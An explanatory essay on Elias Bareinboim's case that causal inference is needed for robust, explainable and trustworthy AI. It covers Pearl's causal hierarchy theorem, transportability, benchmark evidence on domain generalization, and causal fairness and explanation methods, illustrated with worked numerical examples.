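# Elias Bareinboim on causality as the basis for robust, explainable and trustworthy AI

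## Bareinboim's claim and the theorem behind it

Elias Bareinboim is a computer scientist at Columbia University who works on causal inference, the study of how to use data and background knowledge to determine what causes what and what effects an action would have. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Judea Pearl, the Turing Award winner who developed much of the field's mathematics, and he now directs Columbia's CausalAI Laboratory. A draft of his textbook on causal AI is public. His central claim is that several familiar weaknesses of AI all come from the lack of an explicit account of cause and effect, and that more data and computing power will not make up for it.

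### The argument

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) states the claim briefly in its opening pages. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, error and reward.) The three authors say that AI systems in real use are brittle, need too much data, adapt badly to new conditions and are opaque, so people have little reason to trust them. They don't think the foundations are so nearly complete that "more data, more memory, and more computation" would eventually solve every decision problem. They trace all the weaknesses to a single gap, the lack of an explicit language for the causal mechanisms of a system's environment and for the outside factors that disturb it. They add that none of this is a fundamental bar to progress.

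The list of weaknesses is the least well-supported part of the argument. The authors give no measurements for it, and the successes they mention shortly before it are IBM's Watson (2010), deep Q-networks (2015) and the Go program AlphaGo (2016). Bareinboim (2025) lists a 2020 technical report with the same title in his curriculum vitae, so some of the diagnosis may be older than the publication date suggests. Measurements are needed to determine how brittle or data-hungry current systems are, whereas the claim that scale alone cannot help relies on a theorem, which does not become outdated.

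Bareinboim states the positive side of the programme as five capabilities that an intelligent system ought to have. AUAI's *Keynote Speakers* carries the list in the abstract of his July 2025 keynote at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence:

1. reasoning about causes and giving explanations;
2. making precise decisions from few samples;
3. generalizing when conditions and environments change;
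4. generating and simulating in a causally consistent way;
5. learning causal structures, and the variables in them.

The first three correspond fairly directly to opacity, the need for large amounts of data, and poor generalization. The other two don't obviously correspond to any of the weaknesses. The third is his oldest subject. Much of his early work with Pearl concerns transportability, meaning whether a causal finding from one setting can be carried over to another, and by what formula.

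In the keynote abstract, Bareinboim first notes that many AI scientists and engineers believe highly general AI is close, and he promises to examine that belief critically. He used almost the same wording, including the doubt, in the abstract for *Towards Causal Artificial Intelligence* (Bareinboim, 2026), a talk at the Technion in Israel in June 2026. The shorter abstract for his September talk, *Towards Causal AI* (Bareinboim, 2026), keeps the five capabilities but omits the sentence expressing doubt, which is only weak evidence that he changed his mind.

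### Causal models, with aspirin as the example

The theorem needs some vocabulary. A structural causal model describes a system as a set of assignments. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from four ingredients: a set V of observed variables, a set U of background factors that nobody observes, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over U. Each function sets its variable from that variable's direct causes (its "parents") and from some of the background factors:

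vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

The arrow is an assignment, as in a computer program. Changing a cause changes its effect, and never the other way round.

Let X be 1 if a person with a headache takes aspirin and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the headache is gone an hour later and 0 if not. The rule for Y includes X and hidden variables such as how bad the headache was at the start. Severity is probably in the rule for X too, since people are more likely to take aspirin when the pain is bad. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Here it would make aspirin look less effective than it is, because the people who take it tend to have headaches that are harder to get rid of.

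A causal diagram shows which variables directly affect which others but leaves out the exact functions. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and a dashed two-headed arrow connects any two variables that share an unobserved cause. If nobody recorded severity, the aspirin diagram has an ordinary arrow from X to Y and a dashed one between them.

The notation do(X = 1) means setting X to 1 by outside action, rather than observing that it is 1. To compute the result, one replaces the rule for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other rule and the probabilities over U unchanged. Severity then no longer affects who takes the tablet. A randomized trial does much the same thing physically, by handing out the tablets at random.

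With this in hand one can sort questions into three layers, which Bareinboim and his co-authors call Pearl's causal hierarchy.

| Layer | Activity | Form of the answer | Question about aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeing | probability of y, given x | How often does the headache go among people who chose to take aspirin? |
| 2 | Doing | probability of y, given do(x) | How often would it go if everyone took aspirin? |
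| 3 | Imagining | probability of y had X been x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred | This person took aspirin and the headache went. Would it have gone anyway? |

Anyone who has the full model can calculate the answers at all three layers. Usually nobody has it.

Answers at different layers can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug guarantees survival for the resistant patients and death for the rest. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones do. But if everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks effective in the records because doctors give it mostly to the patients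 it helps. The layer 3 result is that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In that example, someone wrote down the model first and derived the answers from it. A learner starts with data and no model. This would matter little if the layer-1 facts always determined the layer-2 facts, because any model that fitted the observations would also give the right effects of actions.

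The causal hierarchy theorem rules this out. It covers all structural causal models over the same finite set of observed variables, with no causal loops. For almost every such model, answers at a lower layer do not fix the answers at a higher one. Formally, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one for a given model if every other model that matches it on all the lower layer's answers also matches it on all the higher layer's. The models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. (The measure is Lebesgue measure, which generalizes volume, taken over classes of models that agree on everything at layer 3.)

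An example with two coins shows the first gap. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and X has no influence on Y.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | X ← coin, Y ← X | X ← hidden coin, Y ← the same hidden coin |
| Observed pairs (X, Y) | (0, 0) half the time, (1, 1) half the time | (0, 0) half the time, (1, 1) half the time |
| Chance that Y = 1 when X is seen to be 1 | 1 | 1 |
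| Chance that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the last row differs. Setting X to 1 in model A also sets Y to 1. In model B, it overwrites X but leaves Y to the hidden coin, which still comes up 1 half the time. Observed pairs of X and Y have the same distribution under both models, so no learning algorithm can tell the models apart from those pairs alone, however many it receives and however much computing power it has.

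The proof applies the trick from the coin example to every model whose variables depend on each other. It replaces the model with a second one that produces the same observations, but in which a single hidden factor drives all the observed variables and none of them affects any other. Where the variables are independent, the proof instead adds an influence that cancels out in the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore state that layer 2 (doing) never collapses to layer 1 (seeing). The words "almost every" are needed only for the step from layer 2 to layer 3.

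Model A is one of the exceptions at that second step. An experimenter would find that Y follows X every time, and would then know what each individual case would have done under the other setting. But this depends on the copying being perfect. If Y miscopies X one time in ten, the experimenter can no longer tell whether the cases that go wrong when X is 1 are the same ones that go wrong when X is 0. Calling the exceptions measure zero means roughly that they depend on exact conditions such as perfect copying.

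A medical example from the same paper shows what can be lost at the second gap. In one world, treatment and recovery are decided by independent coin flips. In the other, treatment saves the patients who would have died without it and kills those who would have recovered. Half the patients recover in both worlds, treated or not, so a perfect randomized trial finds no average effect in either. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world, and would have recovered without it in the second. No trial of this kind, however large, can distinguish the two worlds.

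### Where the missing information can come from

The coin example proves that observation alone does not settle the effects of actions, but it leaves open what would. Bareinboim and his co-authors say in a footnote that the theorem should not be read as a general impossibility result. It implies that answering questions at a given layer takes *knowledge* at that layer or above, in the form of an experiment or an assumption.

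An assumption can go surprisingly far. Return to the drug, and suppose someone supplies the diagram: doctors look at hypertension when they decide whom to treat, and nothing else that influences their choice has any bearing on survival. Then a standard formula, the back-door adjustment, turns the misleading records into the right answer:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is whether the patient has hypertension. The calculation averages the survival rates of patients with and without it, weighting each rate by that group's share of the whole population. Just under 24% of patients have hypertension; of these, all survive with the drug and 70% without it. Among the remaining 76%, under 2% survive with the drug and about 31% without. The weighted averages are 25% with the drug and 40% without, the same as the survival rates when everyone or no one is treated. The effect is identifiable,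 meaning that the data and the stated causal assumptions allow only one value for it. Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for converting do-expressions into ordinary probabilities, yields a formula for calculating an effect from such data whenever one exists.

The records cannot confirm that the diagram is correct, though. The same records could come from a world in which survival depends directly on the hidden factors, the drug has no effect, and 44% of patients survive whether or not they take it. The formula would still return 25% and 40%, and both would be wrong. Some methods recover parts of a diagram from observations, but they require a further assumption, such as that the independences in the data are not coincidences.

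When the confounder wasn't recorded, an experiment may be the only way to learn a treatment's effect. In 2020 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked on Twitter whether people would want to outlaw a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate when the human surgeon cures 80%. Bareinboim and colleagues answer with a case in which patients pick their own physician and the survival rates match Hinton's figures, 90% among those who choose the AI and 80% among those who choose the human. But they set the hidden causes so that sending everyone to the AI would save 89%, and sending everyone to the human 94%. A randomized trial would reveal this reversal, but the survival rates among patients who chose for themselves would not. The trial would still miss that each group does better with the physician it was inclined to avoid, so giving every patient the opposite of their own choice would save 95%. The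 example is artificial, and Bareinboim and colleagues offer no evidence that real patients behave this way, but it shows that a success rate alone doesn't justify a policy.

How far the theorem limits a real AI system depends on where the system gets its information, which the theorem does not specify. Bareinboim and his co-authors place supervised and unsupervised learning, where a system finds patterns in data it is given, at layer 1, and reinforcement learning, where it acts and observes the results, at layer 2. The theorem therefore fully supports the remark about "more data, more memory, and more computation" only when the extra data are also passively collected. A system that can run experiments gets layer-2 data, and more of that data does help it answer layer-2 questions. The theorem rules out answering every causal question correctly from observations without further assumptions,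 but it does not rule out answering particular ones correctly. A system might also pick up the necessary assumptions elsewhere, as language models may do from human writing about causes.

### Loss of control

Bareinboim has also connected causality to the fear that people may lose control of AI. Columbia Engineering's *Team Led by Elias Bareinboim Wins $5M NSF Grant to Transform AI* (2023) announced US National Science Foundation funding for his team's work on causal methods in AI decision-making. In the announcement, he says he is usually optimistic but does not find the concerns far-fetched. He says most systems are black boxes and even the engineers who build them have no idea why they act as they do, so it is reasonable to worry about a "potential loss of control".

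The hierarchy theorem does not support this conclusion. It concerns a learner who cannot see the mechanisms, whereas a neural network's engineers have access to every function in it and can intervene on any part. In principle, they can compute answers about the network at all three layers of the hierarchy. They lack a description short enough for a person to follow, which is a different problem from an AI system's ignorance of causes in the outside world. Bareinboim links the two problems through a hope that systems built on causal principles, as scientific theories are, would communicate better with people and be safer and more trustworthy, but the announcement contains no result showing that they would.

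It does contain a comparison with aviation. Nobody puts 200 people in an airplane and finds out by trial and error how to make it fly; engineers had to understand physics well first. Bareinboim calls this a fine example of scientists and engineers working together over a long time. He thinks designing intelligence is even harder and should not proceed "by purely trial and error". The word "purely" matters because, by his own theorem, experiments are one of the few sources of causal knowledge.

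## Does holding up under changed conditions require causal knowledge?

A prediction system trained in one hospital or state often does worse in another. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and use a distribution shift. Coping with such shifts is third on Bareinboim's list of capabilities. This part of his argument has the most theoretical support, but also the most data against it.

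### Carrying an effect from one city to another

Suppose a trial in one city finds that 80% of young patients and 40% of old patients recover when treated. A quarter of the city's people are old, so treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. In a second city, three quarters of the people are old. Its officials have a census but no trial, and they want to know what the recovery rate would be if everyone there were treated.

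This is a question of transportability, and the theory starts from the causal diagram. The analyst adds a node S and draws an arrow from it to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings, either in the rule itself or in the probabilities of the hidden factors. The result is called a selection diagram, as in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025). Here the only arrow from S goes to age. The missing arrows matter more, because each is an assumption. Leaving out an arrow from S to recovery means assuming that treated people of the same age have the same chance of recovering in either city.

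The analyst then asks whether the unknown effect can be rewritten in terms of known quantities. Let P stand for probabilities in the first city and P* for those in the second, with x for treatment, y for recovery and z for age:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line splits the patients by age, which is always allowed. The second holds because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The third holds because there is no arrow from S to recovery, so the first city's age-specific rates also apply in the second. The answer is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50.

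This is ordinary reweighting, and a statistician might do the same without a diagram. The diagram becomes useful when z is something other than age. Pearl and Bareinboim made this point with two variations in their early papers (the numbers below are invented).

In the first variation, z is only a proxy for age, such as whether a patient has reading glasses. In the first city, all the old people have them and nobody else does, so the trial again shows 80% and 40%. In the second city, 75% of people have them, but only because an insurer pays for them, and the ages are the same as in the first city. The arrow from S points to the glasses. The trial's result of 0.70 still holds in the second city, and reweighting would wrongly lower it to 0.50.

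In the other variation, the treatment affects z. Say z is inflammation, which the treatment reduces and which hinders recovery. The second line of the derivation then fails. If no hidden factor links inflammation to the choice of treatment or to recovery, the right weights are the shares of *treated* patients in the second city with and without inflammation, P*(z | x). If 75% of all patients there have inflammation but only 40% of the treated ones do, the answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.

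All three stories fit recovery rates of 80% and 40% in the trial and a 75% share of z in the second city, so we can't tell from these figures whether the answer is 0.50, 0.64 or 0.70. A trial that measured inflammation in both treated and untreated patients would show the treatment's effect on it, but someone would still have to find out why glasses are common in the second city.

The same reasoning extends to several sources, each supplying the part it shares with the target. A speaker biography from ICML, a machine-learning conference, credits Bareinboim with the first general solution to this "causal data-fusion" problem, which includes combining datasets from different experimental conditions.

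*One Thing Leads to Another* (Hutson, 2021) describes a case in which a system could observe different things in training and on the road. Bareinboim and his students trained a simulated self-driving car on footage from a drone overhead. The expert driver in the footage followed another car, and sped up or braked according to its tail lights. The footage didn't show the lead car's tail lights, so the expert's driving looked erratic and the learner could not imitate it. On the road, the learner could observe the speeds of both cars, which carried enough of the same information to replace the lights. The team's method searches systematically for such substitutes. Correlation alone would be a poor guide in that search. The expert's own brake lights would match the braking perfectly, but they come on because the driver brakes, so they don't help the learner decide when to brake.

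### Predicting where there are no data

Selection diagrams also apply to plain prediction. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct an example in which an outcome Y depends on ten yes-or-no causes and on a hidden factor that flips the result 20% of the time. A variable W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in two training domains but is wrong half the time in the target domain. Another variable, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise, in every domain.

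| What the classifier uses | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that looks best in the first two domains is no better than guessing in the third. A classifier that uses only the causes of Y gives stable results but is wrong one time in five. The best predictor in the target domain is an *effect* of Y. According to the theory, a classifier should therefore use whatever has a stable relationship to the outcome, rather than only its causes, and the diagram shows what that is.

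This target domain is only one of many that fit the diagram. To find the worst one for a given classifier, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. They train these models to make the classifier's error as large as possible while still reproducing the training data and fitting the diagram. The worst-case error is 90% for the classifier that uses W and 5% for the one that uses Z. On a standard test with coloured digits, training against such worst cases gave an error of about 25%, compared with 95% for ordinary training, though the ordinary method had no diagram.

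### Tests on real data

These examples are artificial, and their inventors knew the correct diagram. Causal methods have done much worse on real data. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used image datasets to compare methods for generalizing to new domains, two of them causal, and found that none consistently beat ordinary training. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), recount that result and then ask whether causal features, rather than causal methods, improve generalization.

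They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For every task, they used published research to choose a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a broader set of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, the first set included education and former smoking, and the second added obesity and diet. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained a wide range of models on each set and on all the features together, about 42,000 in the main experiment, and tested them in domains not used in training.

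Models using all the features were the most accurate in the new domains in all 16 tasks, within error bars. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding *effects* of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where such effects were available. Special-purpose causal methods did no better than standard models on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt removed or added single features to check whether their own labelling mistakes could explain the result, and the result held.

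Nastl and Hardt don't think their findings contradict the theory, which is only about *worst-case* error. Under the theory, a predictor built on the direct causes of the outcome has the smallest worst-case error if the features include all of those causes and the outcome's own mechanism stays fixed while everything else may change arbitrarily. Under a mild change, a predictor that also uses other features can easily do better. Nastl and Hardt doubt that datasets like theirs often meet the theory's assumptions, and they say its supporters have the burden of producing real benchmarks where causal methods perform better.

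One reply is that the features labelled causal in these datasets were often not the stable ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationship to the outcome, while many of the others hardly shifted. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the supposedly causal features that shifted most. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. They also ran a small simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model using all the features performed better than the causal model when the non-causal relationships stayed the same, and worse when their signs were reversed.

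Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), attribute the pattern to hidden confounders whose distribution changes from place to place. For example, local wealth may affect health but be missing from the data. Car ownership may not affect health, but it carries information about wealth, so including it improves a model's predictions. In their experiments, gradient-boosted decision trees reached 69.9% accuracy in new environments with only the causal features and 77.0% with all features. Invariant risk minimization, which searches for relationships that hold in every training environment, reached only 64.9% even with all features.

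These replies explain the result in causal terms, and they agree with the example in which the best predictor was an effect of the outcome. They support the theory but not the practical advice that people drew from it. Someone who knew nothing about causal diagrams and used every available column would have matched or beaten the causal selections in all 16 tasks. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Bareinboim co-authored, similarly reports that ordinary training frequently outperforms causal-invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. It gives two reasons: the available data usually don't reveal which features are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly in the setting where the model will be used.

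Some recent evidence favours using causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) presents a program that uses an approximate causal structure to guide how it builds new features for a predictor. Its predictors kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 data to 2018 data. A rival program guided by correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three moves. The result supports using causal structure as a loose guide, which is a weaker claim than the one Nastl and Hardt tested. A predictor can also keep most of its performance without being the most accurate.

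Causal knowledge should help most when a change is large enough to break or reverse a correlation. Nastl and Hardt found this in simulations, and they suggest predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a promising real case. Hutson describes a related example, in which an algorithm trained on hospital records recommended not admitting pneumonia patients with asthma because they had done better than those without it. These patients had done better because they received extra care, so following the recommendation would have removed both the care and the correlation. Since the change would have come from the algorithm's own advice, data from more hospitals with the same admission policy would not have exposed the problem.

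### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The benchmarks cover a handful of naturally occurring shifts. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to cope with a very large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The agent sees part of the environment, is told what has changed, and then makes a decision. The changes include forcing any variable to a fixed value, altering its value by some rule, and random mixtures of these. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. If regret is zero under every such change, then for almost all environments the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that bears on the reward. If regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction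 is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these changes.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. For a simple illustration, let an agent earn 1 for guessing correctly whether Y is 0 or 1. Set X to 1, then force Y to 1 with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. If an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 at p = 0.375, then Y must be equally likely to be 0 or 1 at that point:

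0.375 + 0.625 × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

This gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2. The agent's choices depend on that probability, although the agent never stated it. Repeating this procedure with other variables recovers the rest of the model.

Bareinboim's side can take this as proof that robustness and causal knowledge stand or fall together. It also carries over the limits on learning causes from data. If the training data can't determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, then no training method can guarantee good decisions under every shift that depends on the difference. The other side can reply that nobody needs to build the causal model in. If training produces a robust agent, the model comes with it. (Whether large networks acquire such models in practice is a separate question.)

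Richens and Everitt themselves point out that earlier work on transportability theory established which causal knowledge a transfer requires only for cases where all the background assumptions are causal. Deep learning also relies on other kinds of assumptions, built into its architectures and training procedures, and these may be enough for good decisions in many real tasks. Concluding from transportability theory alone that agents need causal models would therefore be "proof by assumption".

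The new theorem avoids that circularity, but it applies only to agents that are competent under interventions on *every* variable in the environment, including ones they can't observe. It also covers only decisions that don't influence the reward through their effects on the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect to drop that restriction. A diabetes classifier that has to work in a few more states faces far fewer shifts than the theorem requires, so the theorem is compatible with everything Nastl and Hardt found. Richens and Everitt still expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, but less.

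Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) call causality "the solution" for trustworthy AI in the subtitle of *Position*, but they concede that purely statistical methods may suffice when a system has a single goal and the possible changes are limited. One of their examples is robustness to a specific, observed shift in the inputs. They argue that these methods are not enough when a system must satisfy several requirements together, such as fairness and robustness without loss of accuracy, because one then has to know which correlations to keep. That seems right where the requirements conflict, but a good deal of everyday prediction has a single goal and faces limited changes, so statistical methods may suffice for it.

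### When nobody knows the diagram

Transportability theory can determine whether a result carries over to a new domain if the causal diagram is known, but for most problems nobody has the full diagram. Kostin and colleagues make this point and add that no amount of data from the training domains alone can determine whether a set of features will remain stable in the target domain. Bareinboim and others have three replies.

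The first is to compute bounds when an exact answer can't be computed. In one of Jalaldoust and colleagues' examples, the target shares the outcome's mechanism with one training domain and the input's mechanism with the other. A simple classifier errs about 11% of the time in the first domain and 6% in the second. This isn't enough to calculate its exact error in the target, but it guarantees that the error is no more than about 18%, which is useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. But the bound depends on a diagram, and it widens as the analyst assumes less. If the officials of the second city allowed that the treatment itself might work differently there, the trial would provide no information about the city's recovery rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

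Another reply is to learn the diagram, or the relevant part of it, from data. The standard algorithms did badly on Nastl and Hardt's tasks. One of them, the PC algorithm, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and in one of those it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports more success in the easier setting of coloured digits, where its method picked the correct structure in 92% of runs. Accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from 27.2% with ordinary training to 45.2%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two classes. A method that enforced the wrong structure did worse than ordinary training, which suggests that a mistaken diagram can be worse than none.

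The third reply, from Kostin and colleagues, is the most convincing. They use partial causal knowledge to list candidate predictors, each of which would be stable under one possible diagram, and then choose among them using a small labelled sample from the target. For linear regression, they prove that this works when the best candidate's error is lower than every other candidate's by more than roughly log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled target samples, provided there are enough training data and the inputs have not changed too much. When the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably identify the best candidate, even with unlimited training data. Their procedure also discards candidates that do clearly worse than a model trained on the target sample alone, which limits the harm from a bad list.

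This means giving up on predicting outcomes in a place where nobody has collected any, but it suits the second city's officials quite well. They could treat a random sample of their patients and count recoveries. About 60 patients would be enough to tell a recovery rate of 0.50 from one of 0.70 with a 5% chance of error either way. Telling 0.64 from 0.70 would take more than 600.

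## Do explanation and accountability require a causal model?

When a bank turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know why, which often means knowing what would have changed the decision. Bareinboim places such questions at layer 3 of the hierarchy because they concern what would have happened in a case already decided. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) build on the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Even a perfect experiment may not supply that information, as with the treatment that saved some patients and killed others.

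The same can happen with the bank. Let X be 1 if an applicant is a woman and 0 if a man, let Y be 1 if the bank rejects the application and 0 if not, and let U be 1 if the applicant has a trait that nobody outside the bank records and 0 if not. X and U are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. In one model the bank rejects exactly the applicants who have the trait, so Y equals U. In the other it rejects women who lack the trait and men who have it, so Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ.

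| | Y equals U | Y is 1 when X and U differ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women rejected | Half | Half |
| Share of men rejected | Half | Half |
| Share rejected when an auditor sets X | Half | Half |
| Trait of a woman who was rejected | U = 1 | U = 0 |
| Her result if X had been 0 | Rejected | Accepted |

An auditor who sent the bank thousands of applications with the sex assigned at random would find nothing wrong under either model. Yet in the second model, every rejected woman would have got the loan if she had been a man. Anyone who could record U could tell the two models apart by comparing women and men with the same trait.

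### Splitting a pay gap

Accountability enters Bareinboim's work mainly through discrimination law. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute such as sex in the decision itself, and a plaintiff can prove it by showing that a similar person outside the protected group would have fared better. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group, and an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. A statistical gap alone doesn't establish disparate impact. Bareinboim and Plečko's Columbia lectures, also titled *Causal Fairness Analysis*, quote a ruling that a claim must fail if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that causes the gap.

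Their main real case uses 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women on average. To split this gap, the method compares four averages:

- A: what the women earn;
- B: what they would earn if their employers paid them as men, with their family status, education and work unchanged;
- C: what they would earn if their family status, education and work had also developed as they would have for men;
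- D: what the men earn.

The gap is D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C). B and C are layer-3 quantities because they describe actual women under conditions that never occurred. Estimating them from the data requires causal assumptions, chiefly that no unrecorded factor affects, for example, both education and pay.

| Part of the gap | Route | Size, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (B − A) | From gender to pay, not through any recorded intermediate | $9,980 ± $1,049 |
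| Indirect (C − B) | Through family status, education and work | $5,126 ± $778 |
| Spurious (D − C) | Age, race and nationality, which are associated with gender | −$1,675 ± $955 |

The spurious part is negative because it narrows the gap. The three figures add up to $13,431, slightly less than the rounded $14,000. In *Census Dataset Analysis*, a rerun on 20,000 of the records, the figures add up exactly: $10,891 + $5,190 − $1,027 = $15,054.

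A court might well reject the direct part and accept some or all of the indirect part. If men earn more because they work longer hours, an employer can argue that paying for those hours is a business necessity, but it can hardly justify paying men more for being male that way. Plečko and Bareinboim make the same distinction about admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14% more likely to be admitted than women. Considering an applicant's gender would certainly be disallowed, but considering the department they applied to might be acceptable, even if gender influences that choice.

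The analyst, rather than the method, has to decide which routes are acceptable by listing the variables that count as business necessities. In the census example, she excuses differences due to age, race and nationality but not those due to family, education and work, so she finds evidence of disparate impact. If she had excused all these differences, the same $5,126 would have counted as lawful. The basic version of the method also treats family, education and work as one block, although a court might accept hours worked and reject marital status.

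The direct part needs care too, because "direct" only means that the effect does not pass through any variable in the dataset. The census file lists occupation, industry and hours, but not seniority or years of experience. If women have less experience because of career breaks, the resulting pay difference will count as direct, as will any outright bias. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for Adult, another income dataset. Women in that dataset are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are direct under the paper's assumptions. Software can produce such figures quickly, but it can't identify which relevant variables are missing from the dataset.

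The split between direct and indirect effects can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose an employer pays male engineers $10,000 more than everyone else, and a woman who teaches would have become an engineer had she been a man. Changing her sex first and her job second makes the whole $10,000 indirect. Changing her job first makes it all direct. Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders, which would give $5,000 each. A court using those figures would be relying on a convention, though a reasonable one.

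These figures don't show who is answerable, because they are averages over many decisions by different officials. *Mind the Gap* (2024) comes closer, with a scenario in which a government department uses an AI system to predict which employees should earn more than the median of $50,000. Investigators separate the influence of gender already present in the salaries from the influence the system adds when it turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. The added part can be large. If every man has a 51% chance and every woman 49%, a cut-off at 50% selects all the men and none of the women. The investigators send the predictions back and demand that gender have no direct effect on the added part. They have found the step that introduced the extra bias, but a causal diagram does not contain the duties that determine whether the developer, the official who chose the cut-off or the department that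 bought the system must answer for it.

This helps the court more than it helps the rejected woman in the coin example. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that whenever gender acts partly through other variables, its total effect on a particular person cannot be computed from observational data, even with the complete diagram and no hidden confounders. They give two models of start-up salaries that have the same diagram and data, but gender makes no overall difference to anyone's salary in the first, while it raises some people's salaries and lowers others' in the second. They therefore object to a rival definition of fairness that needs the full model, because obtaining that model would mean reading decision-makers' minds or getting into companies' internal systems. But when the decision-maker is an AI system, an auditor may be able to examine its internals.

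### Two classifiers and a box of coloured digits

Suppose two engineers, Alice and Bob, each train a system to recognize handwritten digits. In their training images, colour is correlated with the digit, so a system could use colour as a shortcut. Bob trains on the images as they are, but Alice turns them grey first so that her classifier cannot use colour. If someone changes the colours, Alice's classifier should still work and Bob's should do badly. The zeros are white, so changing their hue has no effect, and even Bob's classifier has to recognize them by shape.

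Lee and colleagues use this set-up to compare three ways of explaining a prediction, all based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. In explanations, the players are variables, and each variable's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the variables could be added. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, relies on observed associations, so Lee and colleagues classify it as layer 1.

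Their own counterfactual Shapley values work at layer 3. For any group of variables Z, they ask how much the outcome would have differed if Z had taken values typical of the population while everything else about the case stayed the same:

f(Z) = E[Y − Y with Z replaced by typical values | the observed case]

A variable's score is the average amount that adding it to the group increases f. Suppose rain and a sprinkler have both wetted a lawn, and each occurs half the time, independently of the other. Replacing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still wets the lawn. Replacing both leaves the lawn dry a quarter of the time, so f is 0 for either alone and 0.25 for the pair. Each scores (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. A method that changed only one variable at a time would give both a score of 0.

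| Method | Bob's classifier | Alice's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (layer 1) | Same scores as Alice's | Same scores as Bob's |
| Interventional Shapley values (layer 2) | Colour gets credit, wrongly even for zeros | Colour gets none |
| Counterfactual Shapley values (layer 3) | Colour gets credit; for zeros, a range that includes 0 | Colour gets none |

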